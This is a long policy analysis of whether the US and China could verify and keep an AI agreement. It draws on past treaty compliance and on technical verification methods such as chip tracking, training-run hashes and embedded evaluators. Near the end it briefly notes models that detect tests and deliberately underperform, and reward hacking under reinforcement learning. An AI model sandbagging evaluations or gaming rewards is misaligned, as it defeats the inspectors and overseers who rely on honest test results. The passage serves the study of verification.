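A state that no longer wants to keep an agreement can withdraw openly. Most treaties allow this, usually after notice, and it gives the other side time to respond. The state can also stay in the agreement and cheat secretly, which gives it a head start. Or it can exploit loose wording by doing something the other side thought was ruled out but the text doesn't clearly forbid. The two governments are then left arguing about whether anyone cheated.

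### Missiles for Pakistan

In 1991 the United States wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American intelligence had seen launch vehicles in Pakistan for the M-11, a Chinese missile in that class, and the United States had imposed sanctions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* shows that China's first promise was vague. Secretary of State James Baker announced in Beijing that China intended to observe the guidelines, but no Chinese official joined him in the announcement, and a Chinese spokesman said only that China "may consider observing" them. After China sent a firmer letter in February 1992, Washington lifted the sanctions. By December, American analysts had reportedly spotted about two dozen M-11s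 in Pakistan. Some US officials argued that China might not have broken the guidelines if it had modified the missiles.

Washington imposed sanctions again in August 1993, this time because China had shipped missile parts. American satellite makers lobbied against the sanctions, which blocked their exports to China, and within days the Clinton administration was offering to negotiate. In October 1994 the two governments signed a stricter text. China promised not to export missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, which covered the M-11 even if it was modified. But the promise did not mention missile parts, which had prompted the sanctions.

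China then kept fairly closely to the wording. According to the Arms Control Association's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, US officials acknowledged that China had stopped selling whole ground-to-ground missiles but went on selling components and technology, notably to Pakistan and Iran. In November 2000 China promised to stop those sales too. In return, Washington dropped the penalties for earlier transfers and again let American companies apply to launch satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic, 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

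Less than a year after the new promise, in early 2001, a Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. The United States imposed sanctions on the company that September. China didn't publish the export controls it had promised until August 2002, as the two governments prepared for a summit that October. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, notes that US intelligence was still reporting missile-related supplies to Pakistan in 2011, mostly from private firms.

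The Clinton administration took until 2000 to conclude officially that Pakistan had received complete Chinese M-11 missiles. Analysts had informants, intercepted messages and satellite photographs of crates at an air base, but apparently no photograph of a missile outside its crate. Politics probably also delayed the conclusion, because a formal finding would have triggered harsher sanctions by law and the administration wanted to trade with China.

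Beijing had its own grievance, over American arms sales to Taiwan. In 1982 the United States had said it would gradually reduce them, but in September 1992 it agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. The reported M-11 deliveries came about two months later. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it.

In a smaller case, it was unclear who had broken the promise. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, suitable for uranium-enrichment machines, for about $70,000. China's leaders said they hadn't known. The CIA's director thought officials at some level had probably approved the sale, but the State Department found no evidence that the government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme and imposed no sanctions. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because companies do most AI development and a government can fail to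 control them or use them to conceal its own role.

### The alleged nuclear test

China stopped testing nuclear weapons in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out a test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

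The treaty organisation (CTBTO, 2026) reported that its sensors had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans gave. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the organisation couldn't determine what had caused them. The treaty provides for further checks in disputed cases, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by China, the United States and seven other countries.

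The State Department puts the explosion at about 10 tonnes if there was no cavity. A cavity in hard rock can make an explosion appear 20 to 40 times smaller, so an explosion in one would have been 200 to 400 tonnes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, says that is too large for the non-nuclear experiments the treaty allows. It adds that the double signal fits an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity.

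That explanation works only if both events happened in the same place. The CTBTO's coordinates put them almost 60 kilometres apart, although positions for such faint signals are very uncertain. SWP places them beneath the Lop Nur test site. But Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that detected a small signal from the region, cautioned that it couldn't determine the exact location.

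Other researchers have found no decisive evidence. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) reprocessed the monitoring data with a more sensitive method and found 12 small seismic events in the region that day, as many as on the day before. Their timing suggested most came from mining and other industry. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

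Both governments have given outsiders reasons to doubt them. China calls the American charge that it secretly conducted a nuclear test groundless, and one of its envoys said it had "always adhered" to the moratorium, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). But China turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 hadn't mentioned such a test, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out. The United States may have secret evidence, but it also had a motive to make the charge, because Trump had already announced that he wanted to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

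The dispute is harder to settle because the treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. The five main nuclear powers have accepted that any self-sustaining chain reaction counts, but Rodgers and Bermudez explain that the exact boundary is technically difficult to draw. A state can also cross it by accident, as when an American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tonnes of TNT.

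The accusation has led to talks as well as threats. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet American discussions with China. It also cites a CNN report that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories, which senior Chinese officials denied. In October the US mission to the United Nations called the treaty "unverifiable". A week earlier the United States had set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026).

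Since 1996, China has been accused only of nuclear tests too small for the monitoring network to identify.

### Trade, hacking and a banned gas

China's record in the World Trade Organization (WTO) is similarly mixed. When it joined in December 2001, its promises included cutting tariffs and reporting its subsidies. It cut the tariffs broadly on schedule, and any exporter could check them. But it didn't file its first subsidy report until 2006, and it left out subsidies from local governments until 2016. China also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. American investigators concluded in 2018 that Chinese officials pressed companies to hand it over anyway, often orally, which left little evidence. China denied that it forced companies to do this.

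When China loses a WTO case, it usually changes the rule in question, though often late. In 2010 it sharply cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States, the European Union and Japan won their case in 2014, and China dropped the quotas in January 2015. The WTO doesn't require the losing country to compensate others for past harm, so China benefited from the quotas for several years without penalty.

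The 2015 agreement on hacking was much shorter. Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying or provide for inspections or penalties. But the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and was threatening sanctions just before Xi's visit.

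The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen by about 90% in two years. Most of that fall came before the agreement, so the criminal charges and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may explain more of it. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later American prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from dozens of companies. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and threats of further penalties had less force.

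CFC-11, a gas once used in factories to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required China to end production by 2010. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US atmospheric agency NOAA reported that global emissions had been rising since about 2012. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam makers who openly admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

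Beijing responded with inspections and prosecutions, and emissions from the region had fallen to roughly their earlier level by 2019. There is no good evidence that the central government wanted the gas produced. Small factories had broken Chinese law to save money, and local officials hadn't stopped them. Foreign scientists found the breach without entering China, but it took them about five years.

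### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The worst known case of cheating on an arms treaty is the Soviet Union's violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and a country that suspected a breach could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Civilian drug and vaccine research used much of the same equipment, which made the cover story believable.

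In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Another defector, Ken Alibek, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its own programme in 1969.

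The Soviet Union behaved differently when satellites could watch it. It mostly kept to the SALT limits on missile launchers, but it also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, years before it could have begun operating. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down.

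### The American record, seen from Beijing

Chinese analysts who fear that a later president would undo an AI deal can cite many examples. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States and had reason to worry that a missile defence might stop them. It left the INF Treaty in 2019. In 2024 it sent the Philippines a launcher for missiles that the treaty would have banned and that can reach the Chinese mainland.

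China wasn't a party to either treaty, but it helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The US government then punished Chinese companies for buying Iranian oil. The United States has also left the Paris climate agreement twice, in 2020 and, after rejoining, in January 2026.

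American officials had reasons for withdrawing from these agreements. Russia had very probably broken the INF Treaty with a new missile, and critics of the Iran deal objected that its main limits would expire. The ABM, INF and Paris agreements all allowed withdrawal, and the United States gave notice. Even when a withdrawal was legal, partners that had made concessions lost what they had bargained for.

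The United States has also bent the rules of agreements it stayed in. In 2020 it reinterpreted the missile guidelines it had once pressed China to follow, to make large drones easier to sell. In 2022 it rejected a WTO ruling against its steel and aluminium tariffs in a case China had brought. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises American officials for accusing others of violations on thin evidence while pulling out of agreements such as the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights.

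### Do states cheat when nobody can see?

A simple hypothesis that would explain much of this record is that states keep agreements when a breach would be noticed and would hurt them, and break agreements when neither is true.

| Promise | Could outsiders see a breach? | Likely cost of a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: no whole missiles (1994) | Fairly well | Sanctions, often waived | Largely kept |
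| China: no missile parts (2000) | Poorly | Sanctions on single firms | Broken within a year |
| China: no nuclear tests (1996) | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | High | No known large test; a small one alleged |
| China: WTO rulings | Yes | Retaliatory tariffs | Mostly obeyed, often late |
| China: no commercial hacking (2015) | Partly | Sanctions, a weaker threat by 2018 | Hacking fell, then resumed |
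| China: no CFC-11 (2010) | Yes, after years | Embarrassment | Factories broke it; Beijing enforced it |
| Soviet Union: no biological weapons (1972) | Hardly | Low while hidden | Broken on a huge scale |
| Soviet Union: no inland radars (1972) | Yes | Delay to later arms deals | Broken, then reversed |
| United States: Iran deal, Paris | Yes | Tolerable for a superpower | Left openly |

The best support comes from comparing how the same government handled different promises. China stopped selling missiles but kept selling missile parts, and it cut tariffs but hid subsidies. The Soviet Union counted its launchers carefully but secretly grew anthrax. Since each comparison involves only one government, its general honesty can't explain the differences.

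Several cases don't fit this hypothesis well. The Krasnoyarsk radar was so large that Soviet leaders must have known satellites would photograph it. The American withdrawals were public, so they fit only if Washington expected the consequences to be bearable. If the only evidence for that expectation is that Washington withdrew, the same reasoning could make the hypothesis fit anything a government did.

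Hong Kong weakens the argument that countries keep agreements when others can see violations. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised the city a high degree of autonomy until 2047. In 2020 it imposed a national security law that Britain called a clear breach of the treaty, which China's leaders deny. China acted openly and accepted American sanctions because its leaders cared more about political control than about the penalties.

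The hypothesis also fails in the opposite direction. As far as anyone knows, the United States has kept the ban on biological weapons, although it could probably have cheated undetected. It had already decided that it didn't need the weapons. The CFC-11 factories weren't following any national strategy, so their case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a government's intentions.

The table's nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased. It omits breaches that nobody discovered, so promises that are hard to check probably look better kept than they were.

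### What this predicts for AI

China's record suggests that it would exploit a vague agreement, but gives little support to the idea that it breaks every promise. If an AI agreement asked for "responsible" development, Beijing and Washington would probably each decide they were complying. A limit on something countable, defined to close obvious loopholes as in the 1994 missile text, would have a better chance of being kept.

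Delay is a bigger problem. Scientists needed about five years to catch the CFC-11 factories, American officials took eight to rule on the M-11s, and the Soviet biological programme ran for 17 years after the convention before Pasechnik exposed its scale. American and Chinese models are only months apart, so a secret AI project that stayed hidden for even a year might already have given its owner the advantage it sought. Later sanctions wouldn't take that advantage away.

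Shared danger may not be enough to prevent cheating. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak killed Soviet citizens, yet the Soviet biological weapons programme continued and grew. Its leaders believed they could manage the risk and that the Americans were doing the same work. A government that thinks it can control its own AI might reason the same way, so an agreement that relied only on fear of an accident would be fragile.

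Beijing has to plan for a different failure, in which the United States complies for a few years and then withdraws. China would be rash to give up something it couldn't quickly recover, such as a large stock of chips, in return for benefits due under a later president. Reversible steps that both sides take at the same time would limit how much each loses if the other repeats its past behavior.

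## Checking compliance without trust

A government can rely on a rival it doesn't trust if inspectors would probably catch any cheating and the cheater would then lose more than it had hoped to gain. Given their records, the United States and China have little reason to trust each other. An agreement between them would have to depend on what each side can find out about the other's chips, data centres and models, and how soon.

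### How much detection is enough?

Suppose a government gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when p is below G/(G + L).

If a country would gain three times as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 75% to deter it. If the loss is three times the gain, anything above 25% is enough. Fairly weak inspections can therefore support an agreement when cheating brings a small gain and risks a large loss. A narrow limit, for example on one dangerous kind of research, helps because there is less to gain by breaking it. Penalties add to the loss only if governments impose them, and Washington often waived its sanctions over Chinese missile sales. If leaders thought a secret superintelligence was worth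 99 times the penalty, inspectors would need a more than 99% chance of finding it, which is almost out of reach, and a country that had built one might be able to ignore the penalty.

Several checks can reach the threshold together even if none reaches it alone. If ten independent checks each have a 20% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so together they catch about 89% of violations. But real checks are rarely independent. If five of the ten always succeed or fail together, because hiding a data centre underground defeats them all, those five count as one check and the share caught falls to about 74%.

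Extra checks also bring more false alarms. If each of the ten wrongly flags an honest country 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification and discusses how to handle ambiguous findings.

Detection must also come in time. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. They have a 72% chance of finding it within a year, but if the project needs only six months to gain a decisive lead, their chance of finding it in time is 47%.

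### How nuclear inspections worked

The first American–Soviet nuclear treaties had no inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that each country checked the other's compliance using only its own equipment, such as satellites and radar. The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide their launchers.

The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors visited the sites to check. American inspectors also lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, for almost 13 years. They examined departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Later treaties on long-range missiles also required data exchanges and short-notice inspections.

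Each method covered a weakness in another. Inspectors could check what they saw against the lists, random visits made a false list risky, and satellites searched for sites that weren't on any list.

Civilian nuclear power raised a problem closer to the one in AI, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks which one a country is doing. Likewise, the chips that train a medical AI model can also train one for hacking. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that arms inspection systems, and the trust they needed, took decades to build, and that countries won't have that long with AI.

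### Counting and locating chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. Several start with the chips. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and then follow them through sales, customs and bank records. A sudden rise in a country's chip imports that its known data centres can't explain would suggest a hidden one.

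Chips could also report where they are. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. IFP cites a White House claim that Moonshot used a cloud service to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Counting chips also misses smuggled ones and may miss many sold before there was a register. Epoch AI estimates that chips equal to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were already operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. China also makes its own chips, so an accurate count would require inspectors in Chinese factories.

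Sales and customs records already allow a rough count of chips. Reliable location checks are further off. IFP wants Congress to require them through a bill called the Chip Security Act, mainly to stop smuggling.

### Satellites and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide. They need cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, they give off heat that shows up in infrared images, and they use a lot of electricity. An inspector who knows how much power reaches a site can estimate how much computing it could do.

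A country could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a lake or the sea, or putting it inside a power station. It could also spread the work over many small sites. Photographs and grid electricity meters also can't show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

Spies and satellites are the most mature methods, because intelligence agencies have used them for decades and need nobody's permission. IFP expects that the two countries would have to rely heavily on them if they made a deal soon, before better tools were available. These methods could probably find a new site the size of a large commercial data centre, but probably not a project that needed only a few thousand chips.

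### Records of training runs

To learn what a data centre has been doing, inspectors need records that its owner can't easily fake. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system with three steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It stores a hash of the copy, which is a short code that works like a fingerprint.
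2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and check that the developer's record would really have produced those weights.

To cheat, a developer would need a false training record that led to exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks such a record would be very difficult to make, but he hasn't proved it.

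Inspectors can visit a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 230 would include at least one chip from the run 90% of the time. If the run used only 0.1%, the sample would have to be about 2,300. Shavit's full formula allows for chips that happened not to save a snapshot. If chips saved one every ten days on average, about 95% of them would save at least one in a month.

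His figures assume a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, among 10 million H100s:

| Size of the training run (operations) | H100s needed to finish it in a year | Chip inspections needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | 58 |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they use so many chips. Shavit also considered a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as the H100. Together they would have nearly twice the computing power that Epoch AI thinks existed at the end of 2025. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, catching runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching runs a tenth as large would take more than 2,000.

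The scheme depends on an accurate count of chips, because it can't cover those that inspectors don't know about. It also can't stop anyone from copying a finished model. Several technical problems are unsolved. Repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same result, and the same chips also do work that the rules wouldn't cover, such as climate modelling.

Engineers have started to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Devices called network taps record the data passing between machines, and a trusted computer repeats a sample of the work to check that the results match. The pilot doesn't show that this would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips and a hostile owner. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on servers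 with H100s while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes what it finds, including the failures.

### Features built into chips

Future chips could do some of the inspectors' work. A chip might sign a statement that it has run only approved software, or send an alert if somebody connects it to thousands of others for a large training run. In one of Amodo's examples, hardware could help prove that a set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Companies could then keep serving customers while complying with a limit on training.

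A determined owner can attack any chip it holds. Nvidia once limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and miners found ways around the limit. A government's engineers would have far more money and skill than those miners. Most attacks on hardware leave marks that are hard to hide, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine chips for physical damage as well as read the data they report.

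Beijing is also unlikely to accept an American chip that reports on its owner unless Chinese engineers can examine the design, and Washington would want the same for Huawei's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking features or a way to shut them down remotely.

IFP says none of these technologies is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on them. It recommends prize competitions in which teams try to break mock agreements without being caught. Until better tools exist, the most dependable way to verify that a chip isn't training anything is to switch it off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this wherever inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing. IFP points out that without better verification,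 an agreement to slow AI down could in practice mean stopping it.

### People inside the companies

Inspectors who work inside a company can learn things that no instrument records, such as why it started a project or what worries its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outsiders do this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

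Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will verify safety practices and report incidents. It also says they will monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of this access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The assessment is therefore useful mainly to readers who already trust METR, because they can check little of the evidence themselves.

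Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its evaluators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million after Merrill Lynch settled a case for $415 million. A similar scheme for AI could start quickly, but it would work much less well in a secret state laboratory with a small staff and strict security. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular private interviews, so that employees don't have to seek out an inspector. Even then, a Chinese engineer who told a foreigner about a secret project would risk prison, and an American with a security clearance could face prosecution too.

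### Would a rival government accept inspectors?

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are a weak precedent for inspections between rivals. The companies invited them in, and they come from private organisations whose aims the companies largely share. A Chinese government inspector at OpenAI or an American official at DeepSeek would represent a rival government. Chinese analysts already suspect that joint inspections would be a cover for spying.

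Missile plants were at least as sensitive, though, and Gorbachev let Americans live beside one in return for the same access in the United States. The IAEA is another model. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) notes that governments designed the agency's safeguards "for rivals as well as friends".

Several compromises would be less intrusive. Chinese companies could take the chips that inspectors select to a neutral site, so no foreigner would enter a data centre. Each country could use its own evaluators, with a few foreign observers watching them work. IFP describes a more experimental idea, an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would examine a company's confidential files, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Both governments would first have to make sure that nobody had tampered with it.

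Whether a government would accept inspectors probably depends on what it wants from the deal. China might accept them in return for access to better chips, but it has much less reason to let them enforce a limit that would leave it permanently behind.

### When algorithms matter more than chips

Most of these methods assume that a dangerous model needs an enormous amount of compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published evidence against that assumption. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses how AI companies could agree on limits. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in the Chinese technology press, reports his main findings:

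- Better algorithms have dominated the growth in models' capabilities over the past few years.
- Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. They include some that advanced the frontier.
- A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

A treaty that required a licence for every training run above 10^26 operations would have missed most of the year's Claude models. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define frontier models. Anthropic has been asking since June for a limit of 10^25.

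By Shavit's figures, such a run is small. At full efficiency, about 3,200 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in a year. They would draw just over 2 megawatts before cooling and make up about 0.02% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so a real run needs perhaps three times as many, but even 10,000 would be fairly easy to hide.

The number of chips needed also keeps falling. IFP suggests that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If so, a capability that takes 3,200 H100s today would take 320 next year and 32 the year after, few enough to fit in four ordinary servers. By then inspectors would have no realistic chance of finding everyone who could build a model as capable as today's. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned that because of better algorithms, open-source models and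 further training of existing models, hardware controls would probably not be enough to prevent misuse.

Governments could try to limit something other than compute, such as pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought this measure was much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

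Kaplan regards loss as a good early warning but a poor limit. It misses everything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's own models show the gap (the scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
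| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. And a limit on pretraining might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can encourage reward hacking. Kaplan offers some early evidence that this shift would make models less safe. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better in alignment tests, though the best-behaved model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested.

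### What limits on compute can still do

Kaplan's figures cover only single training runs. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because frontier companies also use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A limit could apply to all of a company's compute use.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a limit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would record every job its chips run, and an independent auditor would check the records. The company would have to move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, that research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. They admit that their basic auditing method isn't good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the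 error to about 6%. In a summary for the AI Futures Project, they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year.

This answers much of Kaplan's objection for companies and data centres that auditors can enter. It does nothing to find a hidden one.

But a small secret project would have other handicaps. Anthropic needed many experiments to discover its efficient methods, and a secret group would have to repeat that work, steal the results or wait for someone to publish them. Many improvements also help large runs far more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Nobody outside the companies knows how typical such a difference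 is.

The most capable models may also still need more than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one participant called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another replied that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its models fell below that threshold, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could be above it. He estimated that even with the latest methods, matching the original Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 more.

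Kaplan's evidence therefore implies that a treaty with a fixed limit on single runs would fail, but it is a much weaker objection to one that accounts for all the compute of known companies. It also implies that inspectors could detect secret projects only for a time. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^27 operations today and inspectors can reliably find any secret run above 10^25. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a country could reach that capability undetected after two years. It might take longer if the agreement also slowed research into better algorithms, but negotiators would still have to keep lowering the limit.

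### Inspections and secrets

Companies and governments also fear that inspectors would learn too much. In 2001, after almost a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections might have exposed the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence work. It also doubted that the inspections would catch cheats.

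AI inspectors could avoid seeing some secrets. The hashes in Shavit's scheme reveal nothing about the weights, and a meter can measure a data centre's power use without reading its files. Amodo proposes that the two sides agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check, while the weights, training data and customers' information stay hidden.

Checking compliance becomes harder if algorithms now matter more than chips. A full record of a training run contains the methods a rival would most like to copy, and an inspector who can't see them may be unable to judge how capable the resulting model will be. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence that it then kept out of the published report, but an American company would be far less willing to show a training record to Chinese inspectors, who could use what they learned to make a Chinese competitor's research more efficient, even if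 they took no files.

Inspectors could instead test the finished model without examining how the company made it. But some models already detect tests and deliberately do worse on them, and a government that wanted to cheat could train a model to do this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a highly capable AI couldn't defeat. Inspections would be most reliable if they began before either country had an AI that capable.

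## US–China agreements on AI, made and proposed

The AI agreements the United States and China have made so far don't limit what either country may build, so they wouldn't need inspectors. The two governments have promised to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in some military decisions. Each promise is at most a few sentences long, and Washington and Beijing don't always describe it the same way.

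| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | How anyone would check; other weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start new talks on AI safety | Dates and agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident and who responds |
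| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions, according to Washington | What "major" and "involved" mean |

### Two meetings under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, but their officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who later testified before the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with a State Department colleague. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese diplomats protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each side published its own account of the meeting.

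The presidents got further in Lima that November, when both governments announced that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The promise was easy to make, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. It also leaves a gap, because an AI system that wrongly detects incoming missiles could lead a president to launch a strike, and a human would still have made the decision.

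### New York and Washington

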